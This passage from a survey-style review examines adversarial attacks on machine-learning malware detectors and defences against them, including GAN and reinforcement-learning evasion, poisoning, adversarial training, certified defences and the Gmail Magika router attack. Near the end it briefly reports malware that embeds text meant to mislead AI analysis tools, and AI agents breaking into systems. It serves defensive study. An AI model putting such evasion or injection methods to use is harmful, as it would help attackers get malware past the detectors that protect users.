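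A high evasion rate is weak evidence that a generator helped unless a simpler attack has failed against the same detector. Adding random bytes is the obvious comparison, and its success varies widely. Random bytes hardly ever fooled the version of MalConv used by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, but they fooled the one used by Ebrahimi and colleagues 12% of the time. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, random additions of 10% evaded MalConv 60% of the time on the dataset where GAPGAN reached 98%. The generator clearly helped, but an attacker could have achieved more than half of that 98% without a model.

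Yuan and colleagues also compared GAPGAN with the gradient method of Kolosnjaji and colleagues on five detectors and two datasets. The gradient method had the higher success rate in six of the ten comparisons, and GAPGAN in four. The rates were 85% for the gradient method and 51% for GAPGAN on one detector, and 74% and 88% on another. GAPGAN was therefore no more reliable at finding evasive bytes, but it did not need the detector's parameters.

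GAPGAN was also much faster than the gradient method, which took more than two hours per file because it solves a new problem for each one. A trained generator needs about 0.02 seconds per file. Altering 3,000 files would take the generator about one minute and the gradient method at least 250 days if it handled them one after another. This comparison leaves out the time and queries GAPGAN needs for training, so the speed advantage matters mainly to someone who wants to alter many files.

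Other black-box methods do not use a generator. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) describes GAMMA, a genetic search. It keeps the most successful of many candidate changes, recombines them, alters the results slightly at random and repeats the process. Unlike MalGAN, GAMMA penalises the amount of added content and sets a fixed limit on queries. It does not run the altered files, on the grounds that its changes preserve behaviour by design.

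*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) used an even simpler strategy. It records how often each kind of change has worked and favours the successful ones, while occasionally trying others. It evaded two research detectors between 74% and 97% of the time, and it checks that the malware still works. Song and colleagues then removed every change that a file didn't need to evade detection. In most cases only one or two were left, which suggests that there isn't much for an elaborate generator to discover.

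*Adversarial Machine Learning for Malware Obfuscation* (Kudirka, 2026), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, tested MalGAN and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes earn a reward. MalGAN evaded detection in every attempt and reinforcement learning in 186 of 250 (74%), but these rates are not directly comparable because the two attacks faced different detectors. MalGAN's target looked only at which functions a program imports, and in its own evaluation it caught 38% of malware with the false-positive rate held below 0.5%. The other detector used the full EMBER feature set and caught 86% under the same limit.

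The thesis is more informative about what MalGAN does without constraints. Kudirka's usable data included only programs with at most 14 imported functions. Against the main detector, MalGAN added an average of about 1,800 to 2,300 more, out of 3,046 possible. Reinforcement learning arrived at much the same tactic, adding imports in all but one of its 216,825 steps. Both attacks changed only feature lists. A program that declared 2,000 extra functions would do badly on the requirement that it look ordinary.

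MalFox doesn't settle the matter either. Its generator chooses which of three transformations to apply, so there are only eight possible combinations, including leaving the file unchanged, and an attacker could try them all. Zhong and colleagues did not compare the generator with a random choice or with one fixed combination, so the fall in detection may be due almost entirely to the transformations.

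None of these studies compares a GAN with a simpler search on the same detector, with the same permitted changes and number of queries. Based on the available evidence, the GAN's advantage is its speed once trained. The vulnerability is in the detectors, and several unrelated methods can find it.

### From research detectors to commercial products

Most of these results come from detectors that researchers trained themselves or downloaded. The same adversarial examples often fail against commercial products, which attackers care about more. Song and colleagues found that examples made for one research detector fooled another research detector more than 80% of the time, but commercial products less than 7% of the time. Dasgupta and Osman describe a similar drop in work by Boutsikas and colleagues, where a single change got more than half of the files past a substitute detector, but only 9%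 of the altered files evaded the real antivirus classifier.

Part of the reason is probably that commercial products don't rely on a learned model alone. Their vendors also train on private data and choose their own features, so a public research detector is a poor stand-in for a commercial one.

Poor transfer offers less protection against an attacker who can query the product itself. When Song and colleagues ran their search directly against three commercial engines, it evaded them 32% to 48% of the time. MalFox also learned from the verdicts of the engines it targeted.

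Louthánová and colleagues made the broadest comparison, although it included no GAN. They used five attacks built against research detectors to alter 530 malicious files that ten antivirus products had all caught, then submitted the altered files to those products through VirusTotal. On average, two gradient attacks evaded the products 1.2% and 1.3% of the time, and two versions of GAMMA did so 0.7% and 10.9% of the time. Gym-malware, a reinforcement-learning method by Anderson and colleagues, averaged 44.1%, even though it had trained only against a research detector.

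Evasion rates varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. Gym-malware evaded one product 19% of the time and another 67%. For the better version of GAMMA, the rate ranged from 1% to 44%. A customer's risk therefore depends heavily on which product they use, and a result for one product doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

Gym-malware's success is also hard to interpret. Some of the many changes it can make to a file may defeat signatures as well as learned models. In these tests it made the files about 149 KB smaller on average, which Louthánová and colleagues attribute to the editing software, because it rebuilds much of a file's structure. They discarded files that VirusTotal could not analyse, but some of the 44% may still have been broken programs that could no longer do harm.

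## Retraining malware detectors on generated examples

The obvious response to an evasive file is to label it malicious, add it to the training data and retrain the detector. Antivirus companies have to retrain their detectors regularly anyway, because malware changes. Hu and Tan tried this against MalGAN, and it failed every time. Later studies built the attack into the training, and their detectors did much better, though mainly against the kinds of change used in training.

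### MalGAN's ten rounds

Hu and Tan retrained their random forest on MalGAN's altered programs, after which it detected 100% of them in both the training and test sets. They then trained MalGAN further against the retrained forest, and detection fell to 0% within one pass over the data. They repeated this cycle ten times and got the same result each time.

The retrained forest's 100% detection rate on altered malware is suspiciously high, because the original forest had caught only about 95% of the unaltered malware in the test set. Altered malware had become easier to catch than ordinary malware. Perhaps the retrained forest had learned to recognise the additions typical of one generator, and little about malware in general. A generator can quickly change the additions it makes.

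The toy detector from the section on MalGAN shows how this could happen. It gave its five features weights of +2, +1.5, −1, −2.5 and +0.5, and the generator got a program with features 1 and 2 past it by adding features 3 and 4. Suppose the defender retrains the detector on many programs altered this way. Features 3 and 4 no longer suggest a harmless program, because so much of the malware now has them, and their weights rise to 0 and −0.5. Feature 5 is rare in the new malicious examples, because the old detector treated it as a slight sign of malware and the generator avoided it. If many harmless programs have feature 5, its weight might fall to −3.

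| Features present | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (original malware) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (first altered version) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 (second altered version) | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 1, 3, 4 (a harmless program) | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The retrained detector catches the first altered version. The generator then switches to features 4 and 5, and the score drops back to 0.38. The old detector would have caught this second version, so retraining has replaced one weakness with another.

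It has also created a false positive, in the last row. We can't tell whether the same happened with Hu and Tan's retrained forest, because they give no false-positive rate for it, and a forest that labelled every program malicious would also have scored 100%.

### Who moves last

In each round, the defender trains on the output of one generator, and the attacker then trains against the finished detector. If Hu and Tan had ended each round before the attacker trained, they would have reported that the defender won all ten. In practice, a lot therefore depends on how long each side stays ahead.

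Hu and Tan argue that the attacker has the advantage here too. An antivirus company must collect and label many altered files before it can retrain, while those files continue to spread. Once the company releases an update, the attacker can get a copy and start work immediately. The attacker's retraining takes only one pass over the data, compared with about 40 for the first attack. By the rough count used earlier, that is about 32,000 verdicts on altered programs instead of 1.3 million.

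Hu and Tan conclude that learned detectors can hardly work under these conditions. That conclusion is too broad for an experiment that tested one type of detector with 160 known features, let the attacker add any number of them, and used no working files. They also don't say whether the forest kept the examples from earlier rounds. If it didn't, the generator could have evaded it each time by reusing changes that had worked before. If the forest had kept every example and still failed ten times, that would be much stronger evidence against retraining.

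An experiment on real files had a less dramatic outcome. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) tested retraining against Gym-malware, their reinforcement-learning attack, limited to ten changes per file. During training on ransomware, the attack produced 1,543 evasive files. Anderson and colleagues added these to the detector's 100,000 training files and retrained it. On 200 ransomware files that had not been used to train either the attack or the detector, the evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%.

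That is a difference of about eight files, which could be chance. They also reused the old attack in the second test instead of retraining it on the new detector, so the 8% corresponds to the stage at which Hu and Tan's forest caught everything, before the attacker adapted. The retrained detector was not tested on any other attack.

The software library that edited the files left recognisable traces, such as unusual names for parts of the file. This flaw in the method was Anderson and colleagues' most useful finding. They warn that a detector retrained on such files may learn to tell edited files from unedited ones instead of malicious from benign, so that defenders in effect poison their own data. Such a detector would do well in a test that used the same library, but could miss malware edited with other tools. It might also flag harmless software edited with that library.

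### Adversarial training

Adversarial training includes the attacker's reply in the training itself. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Here *x* is a program from the training data *D*, *y* is its true label, and *L* is the loss, which is large when the detector's score is far from the label. Δ(*x*) is the set of all versions of *x* that the attacker is assumed to be able to make. The inner maximum selects the version that the current detector gets most wrong, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to do better on those worst versions. Each adjustment can change which version is worst, so the search has to continue throughout training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) set up malware detection in this way and noted that earlier studies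 had only retrained on adversarial examples.

For the malicious program in the toy example, Δ(*x*) has eight members, because the attacker can add or leave out each of features 3, 4 and 5. Suppose training changes the weights of those features to −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The lowest score among the eight versions is now 0.88, so the detector flags all of them. But the new weights also give the harmless program with features 1, 3 and 4 a score of 0.62, so the detector wrongly flags it. Features 3 and 4 were useful evidence that a program was harmless, but a detector that relies heavily on them is easy to fool because attackers can add them.

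In practice, the set of allowed changes is far too large to check in full. A program with 20 of MalGAN's 160 features has 2¹⁴⁰ permitted versions. Engineers therefore run an attack to look for a version that evades the detector, and the detector learns only from what that attack finds. Unlike some of the defences in the next section, the retrained detector comes with no guarantee.

The choice of Δ(*x*) matters just as much. For images, researchers often allow any picture within a small distance of the original. For programs, the set should contain every edit that leaves the behaviour intact, but no one can list them all. If attackers find a kind of edit that the defender left out, the formula gives no reason to expect the detector to catch it.

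Even so, adversarial training has done better than the alternatives in some broad comparisons. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences, and found that most defences borrowed from image classification worked poorly on malware, except for adversarial training.

### Hardening a byte-level detector

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) applied the method to MalConv. They used three attacks guided by the detector's gradients. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps, and the third adds bytes at the end.

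Lucas and colleagues made each training batch from four ordinary files and four altered ones, which they produced by attacking the latest version of the detector. One pass over the data with the full rewriting attack would have taken about 31 years if the attacks had run one after another. They stopped each attack during training after a few steps, made the code faster and spread the work over 13 servers, which cut the time for a pass to between one and ten days.

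After training was finished, they tested each detector by running the attacks at full strength on 100 malicious files. The attacker had complete access to the detector, and so knew more than MalGAN's attacker did. They also reset each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a detector could not look robust just by flagging more files. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last column gives the detection rate on unaltered malware.

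| Trained on | Rewriting code | Moving code | Adding bytes | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26 | 90 | 84 | 96.1 |
| Rewriting code | 10 | 81 | 83 | 95.4 |
| Moving code | 15 | 14 | 65 | 94.8 |
| Adding bytes | 16 | 66 | 30 | 90.1 |
| All three | 13 | 14 | 21 | 91.2 |

The rows for rewriting code and moving code are averages over several training set-ups. The best single detectors cut the success rate to 6% for rewriting code and 5% for moving it. The often-quoted fall from 90% to 5% comes from the result for moving code.

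Training on moved code helped against all three attacks, but training on rewritten code did almost nothing against added bytes. The detector trained on all three was also tested on unfamiliar changes from MAB-Malware, the attack by Song and colleagues, including renaming and adding parts of a file. It labelled 49% of those files correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector, so an attacker using these changes would still succeed about half the time.

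The altered files used for retraining have to come from a search for changes that evade the detector. Training on files with randomly moved code instead lowered the success rate of the code-moving attack only from 90% to 78%, and training on randomly rewritten code gave no protection.

Training on more heavily altered examples could also make the detector worse. The detector in the table was trained on examples that added up to 1% to a file's size. When Lucas and colleagues included additions of up to 5%, the detection rate on unaltered malware fell to 17% at the required false-positive rate. With detection that poor, the attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

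The amount of computation required remains an obstacle, and the team returned to it in a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). Chaudhary and Doppalpudi compared defences for a feature-based detector in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (2025) and found that adversarial training allowed the fewest successful attacks, 28.6%, compared with 34.4% for their own less computationally demanding method. They consider adversarial training too computationally demanding for production. However, most of the computation happens during training, and the finished detector should run no more slowly than an ordinary one.

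### Fifteen rounds against a learned attacker

Lucas and colleagues used attacks that work out the changes for each file separately. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that learns a general strategy, as MalGAN's generator does. The attack uses reinforcement learning to choose which pieces of code from harmless Android apps to add to a malicious one, and when to submit the result to the detector. It trains against a substitute detector and receives only labels from the real one.

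Against seven Android detectors, the attack used many different substitutes and evaded detection for 78.8% of malicious apps within 20 queries per app. Choosing the pieces at random worked 59.4% of the time. As with the attacks on Windows files, much of the success came from weak detectors.

McFadden and colleagues then used a white-box version to harden the detectors in 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current detector and added every evasive example it found along the way to the detector's training data. For comparison, they hardened other copies with APG, an earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that greedily picks the pieces that help most. They then ran both attacks against the hardened detectors, with full access to them. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that evaded detection.

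| Hardened with | REPLICANT, all detectors | APG, all detectors | REPLICANT, random forest | APG, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| APG | 62.4 | 35.6 | 77.4 | 7.8 |

The random forest is the same type of detector that MalGAN defeated ten times. After it was retrained on examples from APG, it resisted APG well but let through 77% of what REPLICANT produced. Retraining it on REPLICANT's examples instead made it resist both attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples. APG often reuses a small group of code pieces, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, and the detector trains on all the ones that worked.

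The attacker also began to run out of ways to evade the detector, which never happened with MalGAN. In one set of runs, the number of new evasive examples fell from 16,209 in the first round to 221 in the fifteenth, even though the researchers gave the attacker more training time in later rounds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. REPLICANT's examples accumulated from round to round, and its attacker could add only pieces of real code, subject to limits, while MalGAN's could switch on any feature.

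The result depends heavily on the set of allowed changes. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. The extra pieces were of the same general kind as the familiar ones, so a real attacker could get around this defence by using the same technique with new pieces of code.

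Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary malware detection, as measured by the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. In the first month after training, the average score was 80.4 out of 100 for unhardened detectors and 74.8 for those hardened with REPLICANT. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, but one of the linear detectors lost 18. Over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better on average, 29.5 against 26.7, perhaps because training on the altered apps had prepared them for some of the ways malware would change. Both scores are very low, and detectors this out of date need retraining even if nobody is trying to evade them.

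Routine retraining of this kind can undo the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors each month with 400 recent apps, the white-box attack's average success rate over the period was 19.4%, compared with 0.1% without the updates. Adding a round of adversarial training to every update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost the same F1 score as ordinary updates. The attackers in this test had trained on the original detectors and could not adapt to the later ones, so these low figures are weaker evidence than the earlier ones of how well a detector resists an attacker who can adapt to it.

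### Poisoned training data

Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the detector. Companies collect new files from customers, public scanning services and shared feeds, and an attacker can submit files to many of these sources. Planting misleading examples in training data is called poisoning.

An attacker can poison the training data without controlling the labels. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) describes external and crowdsourced feeds as possible entry points for files that carry a chosen pattern. In the toy example, an attacker might submit hundreds of harmless programs that all have feature 5. The company would label them benign, and the retrained detector would learn that feature 5 is a sign of a harmless program. The attacker could then add feature 5 to malware. Checking the labels would not expose the attack, because they would all be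 correct.

Untargeted poisoning seems to do limited damage. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, trained small detectors on 2,000 files and replaced some with adversarial examples. The detector trained without poisoning caught 62.44% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. With 10% contamination, detection ranged from 59.58% to 63.84%, depending on how they made the examples, so in some cases the detector improved. The baseline was poor, which makes small effects hard to see.

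In a larger test with 30,000 files, again with 10% contamination, the detector caught 86.07% of malware when the planted files were altered malware and 83.88% when they were harmless programs altered to look malicious. A company that checks its training data only for disguised malware would miss the altered harmless programs, which reduced detection more.

A defender who retrains on adversarial examples also adds altered malware to the malicious training files. Kozák and Jureček call this poisoning because they measured detection of ordinary malware, which can get worse as a result. They did not measure whether the same files made the detector harder to evade.

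Targeted poisoning can be much more effective. Kozák and Jureček summarise work by Sasaki and colleagues in which the attacker wanted the detector to miss one type of malware. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the detector missed more than 80% of that type, while its performance on other files hardly changed. Narisada and colleagues later reached a 91% success rate with the same share of poisoned data, even though the defender had discarded the 15% of training points that looked most unusual.

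Both studies attacked logistic regression, a simple model, and planting 15% of the data in a training set the size of EMBER2024 would take about 480,000 files. A company can also avoid part of the risk by making its own adversarial examples from malware it already holds, as Lucas et al. and McFadden et al. did. But it needs outside files to keep up with new malware, and attackers can still poison those.

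## Stronger defences for malware detectors, and a test on Gmail

Adversarial training mainly protects a detector against the kinds of attack included in training. Two other defences, monotonic detectors and randomised smoothing, don't need examples of attacks. A monotonic detector's maliciousness score can never fall when someone adds content to a program. In randomised smoothing, a detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a program and the majority result becomes the verdict, so a small enough change to the program cannot reverse it. After researchers showed in 2025 that they could mislead part of Gmail's malware pipeline, Google adopted a defence based on a secret key instead of either of these. This makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

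### Scores that additions cannot lower

Let *S* be the set of features that a detector finds in a program, and *o* any set of features that an attacker adds. The detector *f* is monotonic if, for every *S* and *o*,

$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

If a program's score is already at or above the threshold, nothing the attacker adds can bring it below, even if the attacker knows the detector's parameters. This would have defeated MalGAN, which only adds features.

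The simplest way to build such a detector is to forbid negative weights. In the toy detector from the section on MalGAN, features 3 and 4 had weights of −1 and −2.5, and both weights now become 0. The malware with features 1 and 2 still scores 0.95, and adding features 3 and 4 no longer lowers its score. But the harmless program with features 1, 3 and 4, which used to score 0.12, now scores 0.82. The defender could clear it by raising the threshold to 0.9, but would then miss any malware that has only feature 1, because that also scores 0.82.

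Monotonic detectors in general have this problem, because they can't count anything as evidence that a program is harmless. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an earlier monotonic detector whose detection rate fell by about 13% as a result.

Attackers can also still remove signs of malware from a program, and they can sometimes hide them without changing what the program does, for example by encrypting part of it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which applied the same restriction to neural networks, was therefore too optimistic in claiming as a strength that attackers would have to make their programs less malicious. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or hide these signs, and their guarantee doesn't cover either.

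### Features that additions cannot lower

A monotonic score is not enough if an addition to the file can reduce one of the features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the full requirement. Write *P* ⪯ *P′* if the attacker is able to turn program *P* into *P′*, and let φ(*P*) be the program's feature list. They prove that the detector is safe from these changes if two conditions hold:

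$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P'))$$

The first condition means that the attacker's changes can only increase features, and the second means that increasing features can't lower the score. Many common features don't meet the first condition. For example, the EMBER format records each character's share of a file's readable text, and an attacker can lower that share by adding other characters.

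Gimenez and colleagues therefore picked 40 features that are hard to reduce without a program's source code, such as the number of imported functions. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs and counted a program as evading detection if any attack succeeded. The table compares ordinary and monotonic detectors on both sets of features. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious program above a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

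| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Resisted attack, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Resisted attack, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0 | 100 | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 | 92.7 | 73.5 |

With the 40 features, no attack fooled either monotonic detector, as expected from the proof, but both were much worse at detecting malware. The ordinary neural network also resisted every attack, without detecting less malware, so the careful choice of features explains nearly all the resistance to these eight attacks. The monotonic detectors added protection against attacks that nobody had tried. With the EMBER features, the proof doesn't apply, and the monotonic detectors resisted attacks slightly less often than the ordinary ones.

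ERDALT, a second design by the same group, learns which combinations of features attackers can't reduce. If an attacker swaps one function call for an equivalent, one count falls and another rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attacks 96.0% of the time on the EMBER features. However, it learned what attackers can do from 1,033 adversarial examples, so, like adversarial training, it may fail against changes that its examples don't cover.

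Herzog and colleagues seem to have removed most of the cost in accuracy, at least for Android apps. Their detector, MalSets, uses a language model to turn the text of each feature *s* into numbers, from which a small network computes several values *h*<sub>j</sub>(*s*). For each *j*, MalSets keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app, and then computes

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} h_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

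Adding a feature can't lower a maximum. If the strongest feature has a value of 0.9, adding one with a value of −0.8 doesn't change the maximum, whereas in a plain sum it would cancel almost all of the 0.9.

MalSets can also use features that first appear after training, which detectors with a fixed feature list ignore. In the test data, 85% of the distinct features in the later period had not occurred in the training year. This information may make up for the evidence of harmlessness that the detector cannot use.

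Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it monthly and tested it on apps up to the end of 2024. On unaltered apps it performed as well as the best existing detectors. Five attacks, each allowed to add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, never got past it, but this was inevitable because all five only add content. The advance is therefore MalSets' accuracy, which may not carry over to Windows programs because their feature lists usually include proportions and other values that additions can reduce.

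### Verdicts that small changes cannot reverse

Randomised smoothing protects against changes of any kind, including removals, provided they are small. The detector labels many copies of a feature list *x*, each with different random noise, and the final verdict *g(x)* is the majority label. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and affects every feature independently. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the majority label, and *p* is above ½, then

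$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 < R, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The left side of the inequality is the straight-line distance between the two feature lists. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds because noisy copies of *x* and noisy copies of a nearby *x′* are largely the same lists, so the two votes can't differ by much. It extends to a greater distance when the majority is larger.

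*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with σ = 0.3 in which the detector labels 90 of 100 copies malicious. Because 100 copies are only a sample, the paper uses a cautious estimate of about 0.78 for *p*. Φ⁻¹(0.78) is about 0.77, so *R* is about 0.3 × 0.77, or 0.23.

That is a very short distance if features are ones and zeros. Switching on one feature moves the list by 1, more than four times *R*, and MalGAN could switch on dozens. Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection. An altered image has to look unchanged to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can change as much as they like as long as the program still works.

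Smoothing barely changed accuracy in Giri and colleagues' tests. A tree-based detector went from 99.75% to 99.81%, and MalConv from 98.70% to 98.33%. Their evidence that smoothing helps against attacks is weaker. When they rewrote real malware with a tool that preserves its behaviour, the ordinary tree-based detector still caught 99.80% of it and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the rewriting rarely worked even without smoothing. A large gap appeared only when they also corrupted the feature lists at random. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and real attackers choose their changes deliberately.

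It is also doubtful that their certificate is valid. The formula assumes noise on every feature, but the method they describe sets 20% of the feature groups to zero and adds noise to only 10% of the remaining features, so each feature is unchanged in about 72% of the copies. If the detector relied on one feature whose value was right at a cut-off, a tiny change to that feature, within the certified distance, could flip all of those votes at once.

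Other versions of smoothing work directly on a file's bytes. Some delete or blank out random bytes in each copy, and others classify each chunk of the file separately and take a vote. Ponte and colleagues included many of these in their comparison of 30 detectors. The table shows robustness scores for four byte-level networks. A score of 1 would mean the network caught all altered malware, however large the changes.

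| Network | Ordinary | Random deletion | Random blanking | Fixed-size chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Smoothing made the two most robust networks worse and improved the other two only slightly. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the voting is the cause, because some of their attacks insert large amounts of material from harmless programs. Suppose 10 of a file's 12 chunks are classified as malicious. If the attacker adds enough harmless material to create nine more chunks classified as benign, the benign votes win 11 to 10. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only smaller changes.

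Random deletion lowered MalConv's F1 score on ordinary files from 0.99 to 0.96, and random blanking lowered it to 0.92. Both methods classify 100 copies of each file, which raises the time per file from about 0.02 seconds to about two seconds, judging by the benchmark's speed scores. The chunk methods are as fast as the original network or somewhat slower. The benchmark may overstate how well smoothing resists attacks, because Ponte and colleagues tested the smoothed detectors only on files made to fool other detectors. Attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computation.

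### The file-type router in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail detects malware. Gmail first checks attachments against malware signatures. It then identifies each file's type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika doesn't determine whether a file is malicious. But if an attacker gets it to misidentify a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that is unlikely to recognise it, and the attacker may not have to fool the PDF scanner.

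Google had published Magika as open-source software, including its weights (the trained parameters), and Gmail was using the same weights. This made the attack much easier, because an attacker could download the model, compute its gradients and perfect a file in private before sending anything to Gmail. Attackers usually have to rely on transfer from a substitute detector, which often fails against commercial products. Magika's developers had not designed it to withstand such attacks, and had said so.

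Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Changing five of those bytes misled it in 90% of cases when the file didn't have to work afterwards. In tests on seven common formats, Nasr and colleagues required the file to stay valid and had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more changes they succeeded every time.

These figures are for misrouted files, not malware delivered to an inbox. Nasr and colleagues describe one demonstration of the complete attack. With Google's permission, they emailed a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. The conditions were favourable, because they had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect. They also had to remove the file extension, because Gmail uses extensions as well to route files. Some recipients would have trouble opening a file without an extension, or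 would be suspicious of it.

### Making the attack more expensive

To protect Gmail, Nasr and colleagues looked for ways to make its private copy of Magika behave differently from the public one. They assumed the attacker would know the method and could train substitutes, but would not have the private parameters.

Retraining the model from a different random starting point cut the success rate of 10-byte changes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one with access to the real model. Having the private model read slightly different parts of the file failed for the same reason. Adversarial training reduced Magika's accuracy from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded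 almost every time.

The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally repeats its scrambling step at least ten times. After one round, a change to a single byte affects several others in a way the attacker can't predict without the key. More rounds would also hide the file's patterns from the model, and accuracy dropped sharply when Nasr and colleagues tried them. Even an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail.

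Fifty bytes is still very little, since most common formats have room for more than 1,000 bytes of harmless changes in the parts of the file that matter here. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort. The attack became much harder, but it may still be feasible for a determined criminal. The defence also fails if the key leaks, and it doesn't stop attackers who can query the live system many times.

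Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers have failed to eliminate adversarial examples in more than a decade of trying, and they set a lower goal of making the router hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. This is a sensible standard for one component among several, since an attacker only needs the easiest way in. They also argue that publishing Magika helped as well as hurt, because it allowed outsiders to find the weakness and test a repair.

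### What criminals do instead

Criminals rarely seem to use attacks of this kind. Nasr and colleagues discuss the argument, from a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and others, that "real attackers don't compute gradients" because they nearly always have an easier option, such as trying random changes until one works or tricking someone into running the file. Nasr and colleagues regard Gmail as an exception, because misleading a small, downloadable router was easier than hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner.

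Figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks are consistent with the argument, but they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the company's research team, Unit 42, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

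None of the 12 appears to have been made the way MalGAN makes malware. Eight were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe criminals wrote partly with a language model. (The report gives seven in its text but lists eight files, which matches the total of 12.) One was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. The other three were a backdoor disguised as a Dropbox installer, a program that steals information and a malicious software component. Unit 42 links these to AI by how attackers wrote or delivered them, or by AI-themed bait in the same campaigns. It doesn't describe any of the 12 as optimised to fool a detector.

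However, the sample could easily have missed such malware, because Unit 42 collected files with a visible link to AI, and a program altered by a generator may not have one. The data from customers' computers also covers only December 2024 to June 2025, and comes from a company reporting on the success of its own products. The security company Arctic Wolf found that signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed. This result mostly shows that the files were new, and provides little evidence about learned detectors.

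More recent reports describe a greater but different threat from AI. In the same month as the 12-in-405 finding, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported Unit 42's view that attackers now had the advantage and organisations were unprepared. In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described campaigns in which autonomous AI agents broke into systems using standard hacking tools. These attackers used AI to automate the intrusion instead of disguising a file from a classifier. Some malware does now contain text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 such samples and found that the best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs.

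## How AI safety classifiers are built from generated data

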